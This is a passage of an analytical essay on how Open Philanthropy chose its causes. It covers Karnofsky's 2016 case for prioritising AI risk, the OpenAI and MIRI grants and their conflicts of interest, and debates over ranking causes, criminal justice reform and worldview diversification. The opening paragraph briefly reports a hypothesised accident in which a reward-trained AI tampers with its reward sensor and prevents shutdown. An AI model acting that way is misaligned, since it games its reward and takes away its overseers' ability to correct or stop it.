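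Karnofsky was mainly concerned about misuse, for example by terrorists or authoritarian rulers, and about accidents. In one kind of accident, a system trained on rewards might learn that it could get the most reward by tampering with the sensor that measures reward and preventing anyone from shutting it down. The system might not be capable of this until after testing, when it was already in use. Karnofsky expected people to take precautions, so he did not think a catastrophic accident was very likely overall, but he thought it likely enough to matter given the stakes.

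*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) explains how Karnofsky came to put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. In one survey, leading researchers had estimated the year by which there would be a 10% chance of machines able to do most human jobs. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034. Karnofsky put limited weight on these answers because he suspected that most respondents had given them off the cuff.

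He relied more on long discussions with three AI researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They and three other researchers listed the main kinds of reasoning that AI could not yet reproduce. It was not clear that the list was very long, or that any item on it required decades of trial and error. Taken together, the group's estimates also pointed to 10% or more.

Karnofsky acknowledged that there was "no solid basis" for such a forecast. He argued that it was not another Pascal's Mugging, because the investigation could have lowered his estimate, for instance if the list of unsolved problems had been longer and more varied. For comparison, he gave no more than a 5% chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years.

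The forecast mattered because Karnofsky was reasoning about expected value, which multiplies the size of an outcome by its probability. At a 10% chance, AI would still outrank a problem that was certain to arise if AI's stakes were more than ten times as large. Karnofsky thought they were more than large enough for AI to outrank any US policy issue. But a full calculation also needs the probability that a grant made in 2016 would reduce the danger, which he did not estimate.

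Open Philanthropy considered work on AI risks neglected. AI research was large and growing, but few organisations concentrated on its risks, and most of these were connected to effective altruism. Musk was now focused on OpenAI, a non-profit AI laboratory, and Open Philanthropy knew of no similarly large private funder. Karnofsky acknowledged that AI companies might eventually do all the relevant work themselves, which would make Open Philanthropy's grants unnecessary.

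Tractability was his biggest reservation. Transformative AI might be more than 100 years away and bear little resemblance to the systems of 2016, in which case early research could be useless. He became less worried once he thought it might arrive within 20 years, since current methods would then be more likely to remain relevant. His advisers had also identified technical problems that researchers could already work on. Even if the results proved useless, the work would increase the number of people who understood the risks. This last argument is reasonable but gives a funder little guidance, because it applies to almost any competent research in the field.

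Karnofsky also thought it would be easy to do harm. Publicity about the risks could encourage exaggerated news coverage, which might lead to premature regulation and turn AI researchers against the subject. Open Philanthropy asked 35 researchers with whom it had no strong relationship to discuss its plans, and made a particular effort to find sceptics. By the time Karnofsky wrote, 25 had done so. Open Philanthropy met fewer strong sceptics than it expected, and most of the researchers with an opinion were broadly supportive. But a few prominent researchers who were probably sceptical declined to talk, and most of those who talked had not thought much about the risks, so their support was weak evidence. Karnofsky still worried that Open Philanthropy was in an "echo chamber".

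### How much the criteria decided

The criteria help explain why GiveWell began to study catastrophic risks, which were plainly important and had few funders. They don't explain as well why AI rose from third place, since Berger and Karnofsky had both used the same criteria in 2014 and disagreed.

Open Philanthropy also treated a shortage of projects differently in different causes. In labor mobility, the shortage had counted against hiring a full-time specialist. AI also had few projects ready to fund, and Karnofsky wrote that he normally preferred causes with more of them. He made an exception because he thought the case for AI was strong enough, and he hoped that staff time would lead to good grants later. The decision therefore relied largely on expected-value reasoning, which depended heavily on the 10% forecast. Karnofsky said that without that forecast, AI would probably still have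 been a focus area but a lower priority.

Karnofsky's forecast in turn depended on his friends. He had met Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt through GiveWell and effective altruism, and he acknowledged that they were not a representative sample of researchers. He also shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. Karnofsky considered his changing social circle a relatively minor influence, but such an influence is hard to judge in oneself, and many of the conversations that changed his mind were with friends or people he met through them. These relationships gave him detailed technical discussions that a stranger could hardly have arranged, but they also meant that he heard most from people who already took the subject seriously.

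Between 2013 and 2015, Open Philanthropy investigated many causes and concluded that most of those favoured by effective altruists, including biosecurity and farm animal welfare, were outstanding by its criteria. Karnofsky found this somewhat reassuring and took it as a reason to trust the community's judgement more. But Open Philanthropy was talking to the same community while it applied the criteria, so the agreement was not independent. In 2012 GiveWell had passed over animal welfare because its staff were mainly interested in helping people, so changes in staff and their values could also explain some of the agreement.

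Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy had deliberately given a few key individuals, including himself, major weight in choosing causes and grants.

### The OpenAI grant

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI. Karnofsky would join the board and oversee safety and governance work with one other member. OpenAI had first asked about funding for safety research, but Open Philanthropy proposed general support instead and expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, an organisation at the forefront of building it would probably have far more influence than one that only studied the risks.

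The announcement disclosed that two of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were OpenAI researchers. It also disclosed that both lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisers when it identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the two leading laboratories of the kind it wanted to work with. Because two of those advisers worked for OpenAI, which received the money, the advice wasn't independent, though the disclosure let readers take this into account.

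OpenAI's backers had already pledged $1 billion, so the grant was only about 3% of its promised funding. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that such a low price was a bad sign. If OpenAI did not need the money, it must have wanted something else, most obviously the approval of a major funder of AI safety. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. One commenter replied that OpenAI had famous founders and no evident need for approval, and another that pledges are not the same as cash in hand. Hoffman answered that if the money did make a difference, it was helping expand an organisation that he thought increased AI risk.

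The grant could still have been worthwhile if Karnofsky's presence on the board made OpenAI substantially safer. Outsiders can't easily judge this, because boards deliberate in private and nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done without him. He later left the board, citing a potential conflict of interest, after Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, helped start the rival AI company Anthropic.

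Open Philanthropy also began to fund the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the charity Karnofsky had rejected in 2012. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) describes a grant of $3.75 million over three years, one-eighth of what OpenAI received. By then Karnofsky thought MIRI had become a better organisation, and he no longer assumed that its lack of expert support counted heavily against its ideas.

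### The 2016 case ten years later

Karnofsky's 20-year forecast runs until 2036, and even then one outcome will not show whether 10% was a sensible estimate. AI has since advanced so quickly that some critics fault Open Philanthropy for being too cautious. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose arguments Karnofsky first encountered in 2007, wrote in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* (2025) that Open Philanthropy had bad estimates of when advanced AI would arrive and how likely it was to end in ruin. He believed these estimates had controlled funding at the expense of saner views, and he invited readers to prove him wrong. If he is right, Open Philanthropy could have chosen a good cause and still funded the wrong work within it.

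Karnofsky now seems more worried than he was in 2016. He has joined Anthropic, and 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer* reports that he thinks humanity is handling the arrival of human-level AI "about as badly as possible". He gives roughly even odds that things will go well if people remain reckless. His view strengthens the case that the cause is important but is less encouraging about its tractability. Still, matters might have been worse without the work philanthropists funded.

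AI risk is also harder to call neglected than it was in 2015, when the two established institutes had about $1 million a year each. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit linked to OpenAI, which is now a company, planned to give away at least $1 billion in 2026. Not all of that money will go to AI safety, and most recipients of the foundation's first $40.5 million were community organisations with little connection to AI. But the foundation has some expertise in the field, and has appointed Christiano to its board and to the committee that oversees safety and security across OpenAI.

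Neglectedness depends on the size of the problem as well as the amount of money. If the danger is as great as Karnofsky now believes, a field with a thousand times its 2015 budget could still have too little. Neglectedness also depends on where the money comes from. A foundation whose wealth comes from an AI company may be reluctant to fund research that embarrasses the company or campaigns to regulate it. Such work could therefore remain short of money even as technical research attracts plenty.

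## Objections to choosing the cause first, and the replies

Open Philanthropy committed senior staff to AI risk when the field had few projects ready to fund. It had ranked the problem largely before assessing solutions, which the philosopher Michael Plant doubts anyone can really do.

### Ranking causes by their best projects

*How should we prioritise among the world's problems?*, a chapter of Plant's Oxford thesis, treats causes as problems and interventions as solutions. Plant accepts that a donor can discard some problems without studying any solution closely. American gun control might be one, if opposition is so strong that no political effort could succeed. Saving a rare beetle species might be another, because so little is at stake.

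The donor then has to compare the problems that remain. The formula used by 80,000 Hours includes the share of a problem that extra money would solve, and Plant sees no way to estimate that share without considering a particular solution. A donor who wants to do the most good should consider the most effective known solution. So anyone who ranks poverty above climate change is claiming that the most effective known ways of reducing poverty do more good per dollar than the most effective known ways of limiting climate change.

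An invented example shows how this can change a ranking. Suppose two causes each offer five projects, every project costs $1 million, and the figures give the good each project does per $1,000.

| | Five projects | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause A | 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 | 10 | 12 |
| Cause B | 0, 0, 1, 2, 27 | 6 | 27 |

A donor with $1 million who picks at random should choose cause A, but one who can recognise the best project should choose B. Most donors fall in between. If a donor finds the best project with probability *p* and otherwise picks at random, the expected result is 10 + 2*p* in A and 6 + 21*p* in B, so B is better once *p* exceeds about 21%. A foundation that must spend $5 million in one cause has to fund all five projects, and should choose A. It would do even better if it could ignore the causes and fund the best five of the ten projects, which average 13.8.

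Real funders don't start with such a table. A funder that has to build expertise, as GiveWell Labs did, must choose a field before seeing most of its options. Coefficient Giving also considers possible solutions from the start, in its shallow investigations. Plant himself proposes only a modest change to the method. He compares it to planning a holiday, where people rule out whole countries before they compare towns.

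Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, defends ranking causes on other grounds in *Doing Prioritization Better* (2025). People who rank interventions directly may list every neglected tropical disease they can think of and never consider AI. For speculative work, the value of solving a problem can also be easier to estimate than the contribution of one project. This second point supports judging a cause's importance before choosing projects, but it doesn't address tractability, which is the difficulty Plant raises.

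These replies don't resolve Plant's worry about rejecting causes too early. A funder who finds nothing promising in a cause tends not to look there again, and Plant thinks this may partly explain why effective altruists overlooked mental health. An investigator who examined three of cause B's five projects at random would have a 40% chance of missing the good one and seeing nothing that scored above 2. A funder could reduce this risk by recording the best solution it considered when it rejected a cause, and reconsidering the cause when somebody proposes a better one.

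Plant's argument favours comparing projects in different causes directly, but few people do this. Rethink Priorities estimated how researchers at ten organisations connected with effective altruism divide their time. About 89% of the work compared interventions within a cause, 9% compared causes, and 2% compared interventions across causes. But these shares depend on treating global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks as the only three causes. Under GiveWell's narrower definition of a cause, some of the work within global health would count as choosing between causes. In a discussion of its post, the Rethink Priorities team agreed that the distinction between causes and interventions would disappear if someone divided causes finely enough.

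### Whether causes differ more than projects do

In 2012 GiveWell hypothesized that the choice of cause probably explains most of the variation in how much good philanthropists do. Testing this requires evidence on how much effectiveness differs both between causes and within them. The largest collection of such evidence in this report is 80,000 Hours' *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (2023). In one of its data sets, 107 health interventions in poor countries saved an average of 23 years of healthy life per $1,000, while the best 2.5% saved 250, or 11 times as many. Across the main data sets, which also cover education, social policy and climate change, the best 2.5% were roughly 8 to 20 times as cost-effective as the average.

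A donor can't expect to gain as much as the highest estimates suggest, because those estimates are partly due to luck and other funders may already have paid for the best interventions. In the health data, bednets provided 90 years of healthy life per $1,000, but GiveWell's 2022 estimates imply only about 6. 80,000 Hours guesses that the best measurable interventions in a cause are actually 3 to 10 times better than the average. It expects a wider spread when hard-to-measure work such as research and lobbying is included.

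The evidence on differences between causes is thinner. The average health intervention in poor countries did about 25 times as much good for the money as the average public health intervention in Britain, and more than even the best 2.5% of the British ones. In this case, choosing the field matters more than choosing well within it. In the United States, education programmes returned about four times as much per dollar as criminal justice programmes, counting only programmes with positive returns. But the best education programmes returned about six times the education average, so choosing well within education could raise returns at least as much as choosing education over criminal justice.

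None of these data sets puts AI safety, farm animals and malaria on a common scale. 80,000 Hours believes causes often differ by a factor of a hundred or a thousand, but it argues for this separately. In 2025, Rethink Priorities still listed the spread within and between causes as a subject for future research.

GiveWell qualified its hypothesis within about a year. Its post *Flow-through effects* grants that a strong project on the right problem will probably do more good than a strong project on the wrong one. But a donor, particularly an individual with little information, may not have that choice, and should consider funding work on a less important problem if it offers much better projects. The post also argues that people who receive help go on to help others, so bednets could conceivably be the best way to improve women's education. The more good a project does indirectly, the less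 it may matter which problem the donor meant to solve.

GiveWell had also become less confident that it could easily find neglected causes. It had expected few funders to care about asteroid impacts, but found tens of millions of dollars going to asteroid detection. If other funders keep moving into neglected fields, the differences between causes should shrink. GiveWell still believed that strategic cause selection would let it do far more good, but it now thought that only detailed research could show which causes were underfunded.

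The hypothesis is most convincing for a donor who would otherwise choose among all charities by sentiment or chance. Causes that have passed careful screening probably differ less in value, so a funder choosing among them may gain as much from finding an excellent project or programme officer as from choosing the best cause.

### Leaving criminal justice reform

Open Philanthropy screened causes, and criminal justice reform passed. In 2015 it hired Chloe Cockburn to lead the programme, and described the decision as substantially a bet on her. Sempere (2022), in *A Critical Review of Open Philanthropy’s Bet On Criminal Justice Reform*, counted about $200 million in grants from 2013 to 2021 and concluded that the money would probably have done more good elsewhere.

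He compared the cost of gaining one quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is a year of life in full health or its equivalent.

| Use of the money | Range of cost per QALY | Average cost divided by average benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic criminal justice reform | $1,300–290,000 | $8,160 |
| Closing Rikers Island, a New York jail | $200–19,000 | $837 |
| Cash transfers through GiveDirectly | $160–2,700 | $690 |
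| Bednets from the Against Malaria Foundation | $90–800 | $245 |

For systemic reform, Sempere assumed that $2–20 billion would buy a 1–10% chance of cutting the prison population by 25–75%, and that success would bring the change forward by 5 to 50 years. He valued each year of imprisonment avoided at 0.2 to 6 QALYs. He first reported an average cost of $76,000 per QALY, but commenters pointed out that this averaged the cost per QALY over every scenario, so scenarios where reform achieved almost nothing dominated it. He then added the figures in the last column, which he considered a better measure.

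Sempere argued that bednets were clearly better than systemic reform because the two ranges don't overlap. That is too confident, because the ranges reflect only the uncertainty he built into his guesses. His main model leaves out the cost of running prisons and any effect on crime, and he listed his unfamiliarity with the research among its main weaknesses. Still, Open Philanthropy's estimates also favoured global health charities over the programme. Cockburn said in 2020 that the programme was about a quarter as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities by those estimates, though she thought they missed much of its value. By Sempere's figures, it was about one thirty-third as cost-effective as bednets.

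His estimate for Rikers also supports Plant's argument. If it is roughly right, one well-chosen project in this cause was nearly as cost-effective as cash transfers and about ten times as cost-effective as systemic reform.

The programme may have looked better when it began. Open Philanthropy valued a year of prison avoided at $50,000 and wanted a return of at least 100 times its money, so it would pay up to $500 to avoid each year. In 2019 it found that GiveWell's top charities could use much more money than it had thought, and it tentatively raised the return it required of new programmes to about 1,000 times. Criminal justice reform fell short of this new requirement, but Open Philanthropy didn't leave the field until late 2021. It announced in *Our Criminal Justice Reform Program Is Now an Independent Organization* that Cockburn's team would become Just Impact, with about $50 million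 over three and a half years.

Sempere calculated that half of the $200 million came after the 2019 reassessment. He suspected that inertia and the awkwardness of ending a bet on a person had slowed the exit, and noted that people who work in a cause have little reason to look for evidence against it. He also saw a suspicious jump in grants in late 2019. Open Philanthropy replied that the budget had stayed at about $25 million a year from 2017 to 2021, and that it recorded multi-year grants in the year it made them. This explains the jump but doesn't answer the complaint about slowness, since two more years at $25 million and a $50 million parting grant also come to $100 million.

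Open Philanthropy's better defence is that it left the cause slowly on purpose. Some grantees had turned down larger grants because they feared Open Philanthropy would change its priorities and force them to lay off staff. Good programme officers have other job offers and may avoid a funder that closes programmes abruptly. Open Philanthropy also hoped Just Impact would attract other donors, and it considered the spin-out an experiment. It could imagine one day focusing on choosing causes and starting programmes, then spinning off the mature ones.

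Open Philanthropy did eventually act on its review, so a funder that chooses a cause first can still leave it. But the parting grant added nearly 40% to the roughly $130 million the programme had already given away, and Sempere doubted that Open Philanthropy would have agreed to that in advance. A funder that intends to leave slowly should include the cost of leaving when it decides whether to enter. Open Philanthropy now at least sets expectations earlier. When it launched programmes on South Asian air quality and global aid policy, it said it expected to work in each for at least five years.

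### Whose values rank the causes

Sempere assumed that a year of healthy life is worth the same to an American prisoner and to a child at risk of malaria. Some critics object to comparing causes in this way at all. Ken Berger, then head of the charity evaluator Charity Navigator, and Robert Penna, a consultant to it, made this objection in *The Elitist Philanthropy of So-Called Effective Altruism* (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2013). They wanted donors to look for the most effective organisations within their chosen cause, but called it "moralistic" to weigh causes and their beneficiaries against one another. They accused GiveWell and its allies of "charitable imperialism". They also asked what would happen to the arts, local charities and research on many diseases if everyone gave this way, and predicted that experts would increasingly decide where the money went.

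GiveWell once made a concession to this sort of view. Its early blog post *When apples are better than oranges* explains that GiveWell promised one $25,000 grant in each of five causes because donors were more likely to trust comparisons between similar organisations. The post's author already regretted the promise.

William MacAskill, a philosopher and a leading figure in effective altruism, replied in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review* article *What Charity Navigator Gets Wrong About Effective Altruism*. He imagined a fire in which a passer-by can save either a family of five or a painting worth $20,000. Nobody would accept a passion for the arts as a reason to save the painting. MacAskill saw no moral difference between this choice and a donor's choice between a gallery and a charity that could save several lives with the same money. Hospital staff make similar comparisons when they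 treat a heart attack before a cold. MacAskill also rejected the claim that giving is a private matter, because a donor's choice affects other people.

When MacAskill asked Ken Berger and Penna to clarify their position, they agreed that it amounted to saying that nobody can weigh one person's interests against another's. His examples answer that claim convincingly, but they do less to justify a full ranking of causes. The fire example compares saving lives with saving a painting, while a foundation may have to choose between preventing malaria now and reducing a small risk of a disaster decades away. MacAskill acknowledged that some comparisons are too hard to make.

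He also said little about the concentration of power. Alice Crary argues in *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (2021) that ratings groups guided by effective altruism have become "king-makers" in animal advocacy, boosting some organisations and partly defunding many others. A large funder has this influence however it chooses its causes, but a shared method could lead several funders to make the same mistake.

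A year before the exchange, Karnofsky (2012) answered related concerns in *Objections and Concerns About Our New Direction*. People feared that GiveWell would become less objective, spread itself too thin, and rely more on intuition in causes where results are hard to measure. He promised to separate the projects GiveWell helped design from the charities it recommended for unrestricted support, and to spend at least as much time on global health as before. He accepted a real risk that GiveWell would become less systematic and transparent, but thought it could limit that risk by publishing its assumptions and following up on its projects. Publishing assumptions lets a donor see which values went into a ranking and reject them, but it doesn't settle which values the donor should hold.

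### Several worldviews and several donors

Coefficient Giving addresses this problem through worldview diversification, dividing its money among several broad approaches to doing good, each based on a different moral or factual outlook. One approach might focus on people alive today, another on animals, and another on future generations.

Suppose a donor thinks there is a 20% chance that hens matter enough to make a campaign for them 100 times as valuable as bednets, and an 80% chance that hens don't matter at all. The campaign's expected value is 20 times that of the bednets, so maximising expected value would mean giving everything to the campaign, even though the donor believes hens probably don't matter. A donor who wants to avoid this might choose worldview diversification, which gives each outlook a share of the money.

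Practitioners accept that importance, neglectedness and tractability can't settle the choice of causes alone. A funder has to decide whose welfare counts before it can judge importance, and the criteria don't determine how to divide a budget among worldviews. Even within one portfolio, comparing causes on a common scale involves moral choices. Plant (2022), in *A philosophical review of Open Philanthropy's cause prioritisation framework*, argues that Open Philanthropy's way of comparing work on health and wellbeing depends on assumptions about what makes a life go well, how bad death is, and the value of creating new lives (population ethics). Worldview diversification also doesn't fully satisfy critics who want openness to different values. Lim, in *Effectiveness and Ecumenicity*, argues that effective altruists can't consistently claim to welcome different moral views while criticising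 other charities as they do.

Sempere thinks worldview diversification has become a "peace pact" between causes, which discourages people from comparing them. He would prefer Open Philanthropy to regularly move money between causes until the last grant in each was expected to do about the same amount of good. Doing that across worldviews would require an agreed exchange rate between, say, human lives and the suffering of hens, and the lack of one is a main reason for dividing the money. His objection is stronger within a single worldview. Criminal justice reform was in the same portfolio as global health, so moral uncertainty was no reason to delay comparing it with bednets.

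The growth in outside donors complicates the choice of causes. Open Philanthropy had chosen causes mainly for Tuna and Moskovitz, but Coefficient Giving's other donors have their own preferences and limits. It can't freely move their money between causes, so its spending across causes reflects what donors will support as well as what its staff recommend. This partly answers the fear that a few experts will decide where everyone's money goes, but it also gives donors' personal attachments more influence again.

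A cause can be worth offering to outside donors even if another cause does more good per dollar. Suppose a donor will give only within the United States and would otherwise fund something that does 1 unit of good per dollar. A fund that does 4 units is a large improvement, even if bednets would do 10, because this donor would never have paid for bednets. Coefficient Giving could reasonably open such a fund for outside donors without putting Good Ventures' money into it. But if Good Ventures would have paid for the same grants anyway, the outside donation frees up its money, and the extra good depends on what Good Ventures funds instead.
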